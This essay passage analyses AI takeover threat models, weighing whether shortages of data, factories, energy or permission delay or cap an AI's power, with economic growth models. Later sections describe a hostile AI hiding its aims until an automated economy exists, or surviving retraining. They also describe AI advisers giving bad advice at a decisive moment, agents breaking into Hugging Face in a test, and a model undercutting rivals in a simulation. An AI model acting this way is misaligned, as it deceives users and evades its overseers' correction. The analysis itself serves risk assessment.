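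Running more copies of an AI agent does little to make up for judgement the agent lacks. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress. Better *efficiency* provides more AI labour from the same chips, while better *capability* reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The tasks are complements, so a million extra agents achieve little if none can do the remaining tasks. The model does not cover shortages of computing power for experiments, which could hold up research even after AIs can do every task.

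Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects the missing abilities to arrive soon. In his 2026 lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he predicts much faster gains within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. But checking a new training method, unlike checking a proof, may require training another large model. Researchers disagree about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Ege Erdil puts it at about 20 per cent and Daniel Kokotajlo at above 50 per cent, according to Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

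### Better at AI research, but not at everything

Even an intelligence explosion might not improve every ability an AI needs to gain power. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. An AI's narrow capabilities could keep improving faster than its broad ones.

The difference may come from data. When an AI tries to make a program faster, it can run the program and measure the result, so it can practice as much as its chips allow. It cannot learn to run a chemical plant or manage a political campaign this way, because the lessons come from events that happen at their own pace and often go unrecorded. Cunningham and colleagues also mention the opposite view, that most advances in algorithms allow a model to learn more from the same data. If that continues, a shortage of records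 would matter less with each generation of models, though it would still matter for questions that existing records cannot answer.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, expects superintelligence by 2030 but has long argued that current models lack basic learning abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says it is naive to assume that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work. A later model might learn a job from a few weeks of experience, as a new employee does, and share what it learned with all its copies. It would need much less data from each workplace, but somebody would first have to let it do the work.

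## Whether shortages delay AI power or cap it

A shortage of laboratories, factories or energy could hold back AI in three ways. A *delay* means the missing input arrives later, and progress then continues as it would have. A *speed limit* means growth continues, but only at the pace of the slowest input. A *ceiling* is a level that no amount of time or thought can raise. For example, an AI that needs a company's permission to learn a job faces a delay if permission comes next year, a speed limit if it comes one department at a time, and a ceiling if it never comes.

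Critics of the takeover stories have usually shown a delay, and sometimes a speed limit. Only a ceiling would support the claim that an AI can never gain power without human consent. Many shortages act in more than one of these ways:

| Shortage | Delay | Speed limit | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | years of waiting for each treatment | if each trial needs the results of the last | none |
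| Factories | building the first automated ones | the time a factory takes to produce another | none until materials or energy run out |
| Energy | building power stations | the growth of the supply | sunlight and waste heat, far above present use |
| Permission | applications and negotiations | officials who approve a few projects a year | only if everyone refuses for good |
| Unpredictability | none | none | how far ahead anyone can forecast |
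| Physical law | none | the speed of light | for example, how much computing fits in a given space |

The firmest limits on AI power come from chaos and physics, and they are far above what an AI would need to overpower people. Chaos rules out forecasting the weather a month ahead, and physics rules out sending a message faster than light, but armies have always won wars without either ability. People could also cap AI power by refusing permission, but only if everyone, everywhere, kept refusing.

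### Amodei's five limits

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, rejects the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days. He also rejects the idea that it would add very little. He thinks people should ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He lists five factors that can become bottlenecks:

- the speed of the outside world, because cells, machines and people respond at their own pace
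- data, without which physicists cannot choose between their theories
- complexity, because some systems are chaotic
- constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the behaviour of governments
- physical laws

Amodei thinks that most of these limits weaken with time and that only physical laws are absolute. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals, help to build a bigger particle accelerator, or persuade a country to simplify its clinical trials. He therefore expects other factors to limit intelligence severely at first, and AI to find more and more ways around them.

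This argument suggests that shortages delay AI power, but its weakness is that getting around them also takes time. CERN took fourteen years from approving its collider to running it. Amodei's fourth factor also assumes that the AI has good values and would not want to break laws or harm people. He discusses AIs without those values in his writing on risk.

In a footnote, Amodei says that AI will keep getting smarter quickly but that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit its effect. A commenter on LessWrong's page for the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, asks how anyone could be confident that these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. This is a fair objection to the claim that they cap AI's power, but nobody can be confident that there is a way round each of them either, and an AI might need to get round several at once.

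Mukunda thinks knowledge itself becomes harder to extend. He quotes the physicist Paul Dirac, who said in 1975 that it had once been easy for second-rate physicists to do first-rate work, but that it was now very difficult for first-rate physicists to do second-rate work. Dirac was describing a slowdown in one science, and a slowdown delays progress without capping it.

### Factories that build factories

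A shortage of factories would end sooner if factories could make more of themselves. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe three stages of this in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). At first, AIs direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the robots and their factories build a complete copy of themselves about once a year. Eventually, molecular machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. The last stage depends on the kind of technology that Kelly mocked in the protein story, but the robot factories would use familiar types of machines.

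How much this matters depends on the doubling time. Ten doublings multiply output by 1,024, so a thousandfold increase takes ten years if industry doubles every year. At 3 per cent growth, output doubles every 23 years and the same increase takes 230 years. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson puts the present doubling time at fifteen years, in which case a thousandfold increase would take 150 years. Hanson points out that doubling times have shortened before, from a quarter of a million years among foragers to about a thousand years among farmers.

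The most detailed estimate is in Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes AI can do all human work at a competitive cost, and can therefore operate robots too. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. From these, he calculates how fast all the necessary industries could expand together if robots and chips replaced workers.

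The main reason for the speed is reinvestment. Suppose an economy has machines worth $100 that make $80 of goods a year, while $10 of machinery wears out. If people consume $65 of the output, $5 is left for new machines, and the economy grows by 5 per cent. If they consume nothing, it grows by 70 per cent and doubles in about 16 months. Today, building so many machines would be of little use because nobody would be free to operate them. Robots would remove that obstacle, since factories could make the workers as well.

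| Binder's assumptions | Time to double |
|---|---|
| American methods of 2017, nearly all output reinvested | about 1 year |
| the same, with time for construction | well under 2 years |
| half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| no fossil fuels | closer to 2 years than 1 |
| the whole economy's first doubling, starting from today's machines | several years |

Binder's estimate doesn't depend on superintelligence or new inventions. He calculates that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make little difference, and that mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output. But the estimate does depend on machines being able to do everything. No fully automated economy has existed, so nobody can check whether the tables leave out something that human workers now supply, such as noticing a fault that no manual describes. A person who reposted the podcast interview by Moorhouse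 (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder had shown such an explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think that the number of robots could double within months even if only the earnings of existing robots funded new ones, and faster with outside investment. Growth could be this fast because, on Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour earns back its price in six weeks, not counting electricity and repairs. The return would fall as robots became common and the price of their work dropped.

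MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite living things as examples of fast growth. Duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in less than two days, and one species of bacteria can double in under ten minutes. These examples show that matter can copy itself quickly, though bacteria don't have to mine copper or make computer chips. Such fast growth also soon reaches a limit. If a bacterium weighing a trillionth of a gram kept doubling every ten minutes, its descendants would outweigh the Earth in 22 hours, but they run out of food long before that.

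Industry would run out of energy in the same way. The Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 20 terawatts of energy from all sources. Energy use would match the sunlight after about thirteen doublings, and waste heat would make the planet unbearable sooner. At one doubling a year, industry on Earth would reach this ceiling within thirteen years, but by then it would be thousands of times its present size. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect any explosive growth to flatten into an S-shaped curve, and say that nobody knows when this will happen for AI research. If an AI needed ten times today's industry to defeat everyone, it would have that much well before growth flattened at a thousand times today's industry.

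### Tasks that stay with people

Many economists doubt that the explosion would begin so soon. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that growth may depend less on what we do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". As machines make some goods cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on whatever still needs human work. In one version of their model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so they get ever closer to doing everything but never finish. Growth stays steady, and workers still earn about two thirds of all income even though they do fewer and fewer of the tasks.

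Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much unlimited automation of some tasks would achieve. Let *s* be those tasks' share of the economy and *σ* the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which they take to be 0.3. If AI did these tasks in unlimited quantity and nothing else changed, total output would rise by this factor:

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

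If AI took over all the work that people can do at a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at about a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth. This result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At 0.5, output would rise by 50 per cent, and at 0.75 it would more than triple.

The formula also assumes that displaced workers do not move to other tasks. If AI takes over 95 per cent of tasks, the formula gives a 3.6-fold increase in output. But if all the workers moved to the remaining 5 per cent, each task would have twenty times as many people, and output would rise about 72-fold. Binder relies on this movement when he says that production could grow twentyfold before an economy where humans do one task in twenty needed more people. His figure is lower than 72 because he assumes that machine work cannot replace any of the remaining human work. Retraining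 workers would take time, but this would only delay the rise in output, not cap it.

What happens in the long run depends on the last few tasks:

| Assumption about human tasks | Long-run result in Jones and Tonetti's model |
|---|---|
| some can never be automated | growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, about 0.5 per cent a year |
| their share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | steady or explosive growth, depending on the other assumptions |
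| machines eventually do them all | explosive growth |

In the first case, automation brings a one-off gain, but growth is then limited to 0.5 per cent a year, at which rate output takes about 140 years to double. Jones and Tonetti suggest a few tasks that people may keep for decades, such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring an old building. Binder replies that an economy of machines does not need babysitters or singers to build more machines. He is right that some human work is irrelevant to industrial growth, but the electrician is a better example for Jones and Tonetti, because a factory that needed even one human repair for every machine could not grow faster than its supply of repairers.

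Jones and Tonetti also estimate how soon growth might accelerate. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth reaches only about 2.5 per cent by 2075, and for about 75 years its path looks the same whether or not the last tasks are ever automated. If the whole economy improves as quickly as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In that case, income in their model becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people, though real growth would reach a physical limit first.

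These forecasts are preliminary and rest on a history of automation that Jones and Tonetti compiled by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. Neither includes the sudden arrival of AI that can do all human work, which is Binder's starting point. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that automation will come earlier than Jones allows. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, against 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. The 13 per cent figure apparently comes from a later version of the paper.

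Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, explain how a single fixed input can slow growth. If an economy can use its output to get more of every input, and doubling them all more than doubles output, growth keeps accelerating. If one input stays fixed, doubling the others may produce less than twice the output, and growth can become slower than exponential. Human labour has been that input, and automating it removes the restriction only if nothing else, such as land or permission, limits growth instead.

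Shortages also give people a reason to end them. Genewein and colleagues note that any mental tasks that still needed humans would become bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate those tasks. So the models of hard-to-automate tasks give good reason to expect slower growth than Binder does, but they assume, without proof, that some task will always need humans.

### Slow adoption

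Narayanan and Kapoor expect the steps between a new model and its effects on society to be slow, so their argument does not depend on there being a task that machines can never do. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives the example of a legal research tool, which somebody has to build from a language model and then persuade law firms to adopt.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says that most office work now goes through the internet, but that the internet took a few decades to have its effects and its effect on productivity was small. He also notes that radiologists still have jobs, although nobody seems to have identified an ability in which they outperform AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If so, the economists' models and Binder's both start from a misleading picture of jobs, because an AI could learn every task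 in a job and still be unable to replace the worker.

Binder answers that slow adoption can at worst delay the explosion. He expects AIs that do all human work to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or railways, since an employer could hand them a job without redesigning it. The blogger dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, adds that profit and the rivalry between the United States and China will push companies to adopt AI sooner. Both arguments are plausible for software but less convincing for heavy industry, which Binder himself expects to take several years to double for the first time.

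Binder argues that a ban on robot factories would fail because some country would accept the robots and become much richer than its neighbours. But governments have sometimes resisted profitable technologies for decades, including nuclear power and supersonic flight, which Amodei cites. A ban on robot factories would be harder to maintain if one country's growth also threatened the security of the others.

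The guide to AI as Normal Technology says that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. This is mostly true of benefits but doubtful for risks, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

### Why power differs from growth

Growth forecasts estimate how much an economy can produce, but power also depends on what everyone else can do. Nineteenth-century European empires had no aircraft, antibiotics or computers, yet they ruled much of the world because their opponents had fewer modern guns and steamships. Shortages could likewise cap an AI's capabilities far below what physics allows and still leave it strong enough to defeat its opponents.

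The faster industry grows, the more a head start matters. Binder points out that if industry doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead has four times its rival's production, but only about 6 per cent more if doubling takes 23 years. Slow growth makes a decisive strategic advantage harder to achieve through industry. A ceiling on production also gives rivals a chance to catch up. If growth stopped at a thousand times the present level, a rival two years behind would catch up two years after the leader reached that limit, unless the leader attacked first.

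Shortages don't make everyone safer, however. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that the weak links that slow the benefits of AI "may actually speed up the risks". Production needs every essential link to work, but an attacker has to break only one. His examples are hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory. In 2021, criminals caused the American company Colonial Pipeline to close its main fuel pipeline for several days by breaking into its computers, and they needed no fuel infrastructure of their own to do it.

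But an AI could damage an enemy without gaining control, and an AI that runs in ordinary data centres needs the same electricity grid as everyone else. If it wrecked the economy before machines could maintain themselves, it might lose its power supply within weeks. Some defenders of the takeover stories answer that one clever AI with a solar panel and a couple of robots could scavenge chips and parts and slowly rebuild. That might work if the robots could repair one another well enough, but making new chips would take much longer than collecting old ones.

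### Advice from the second-best AI

People would have other AIs to help them against a hostile one. Lee observes in Understanding AI that a person playing chess against a superhuman program can run a second copy of it and follow its advice, which gives them about an even chance of winning. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly more intelligent than the smartest people, and he expects rival companies to match it within a few months. He also thinks people will probably still be able to copy the best models and give the copies different goals, although he admits that future AIs may not work that way.

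A lead of a few months could matter more than it sounds. If AI research had sped up so that three years of progress took one, a three-month lead would be worth nine months at the old pace. The lead would also matter more if the AI had used it to break into the computers its rivals ran on.

A more basic objection is that the advisers may not be reliable. Lee's own doubt that engineers can control an AI's goals applies to the second-best AI as much as to the best. Unlike a chess program, an AI adviser might have goals that conflict with its users' goals. It might give good advice for years and then bad advice in a decisive crisis, and its users might be unable to tell the difference. Copies of a hostile AI would be especially poor advisers if training had given them all the same hidden goals.

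Untrustworthy AIs would not necessarily help one another, though. In the vending-machine simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and then undercut it. AIs with different selfish goals might expose one another's plans to win, and people could compare advice from several companies' models. This protection would be weakest if the companies trained their models in similar ways, since the models could then fail together. Checking the advice also takes time. In a fast conflict, people might have to let the adviser act without approval and so depend completely on its goals.

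### An AI that can wait

A hostile AI that lacked factories and robots might not have to build any. It could do useful work, hide its aims and wait for people to build an automated economy for profit. Once that economy could run without human workers, it would meet Cotra's standard of self-sufficiency, and the AI could take over without destroying what it depended on. Joseph Stalin similarly used an organisation that others had helped to build. He became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922 and took most of the decade to defeat his rivals. On this view, slow industrial growth would delay a takeover without making it less likely.

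Binder's forecast shows how people's position might weaken in the meantime. Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, but a government with automated factories and weapons would need them much less. Citizens who had lost the influence that came from being needed would find it harder to make their government disconnect the machines.

Waiting is risky for the AI too. Companies replace their models often, so an AI that planned to act in ten years would have to survive retraining and retirement or count on its successors to want the same things. A rival AI with different goals might act first. Researchers might also learn to detect hidden aims, and they would have more good behaviour to study each year. An AI that expected to lose its chance might act early, with fewer resources and a greater risk of failure.

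How much a delay protects people depends on how they use it. Ten years would be long enough to test AIs for hidden goals, secure power stations and laboratories against attack, and negotiate limits on automated weapons. People could also put AIs in charge of the power stations, laboratories and weapons in that time, and the delay would then protect them less.
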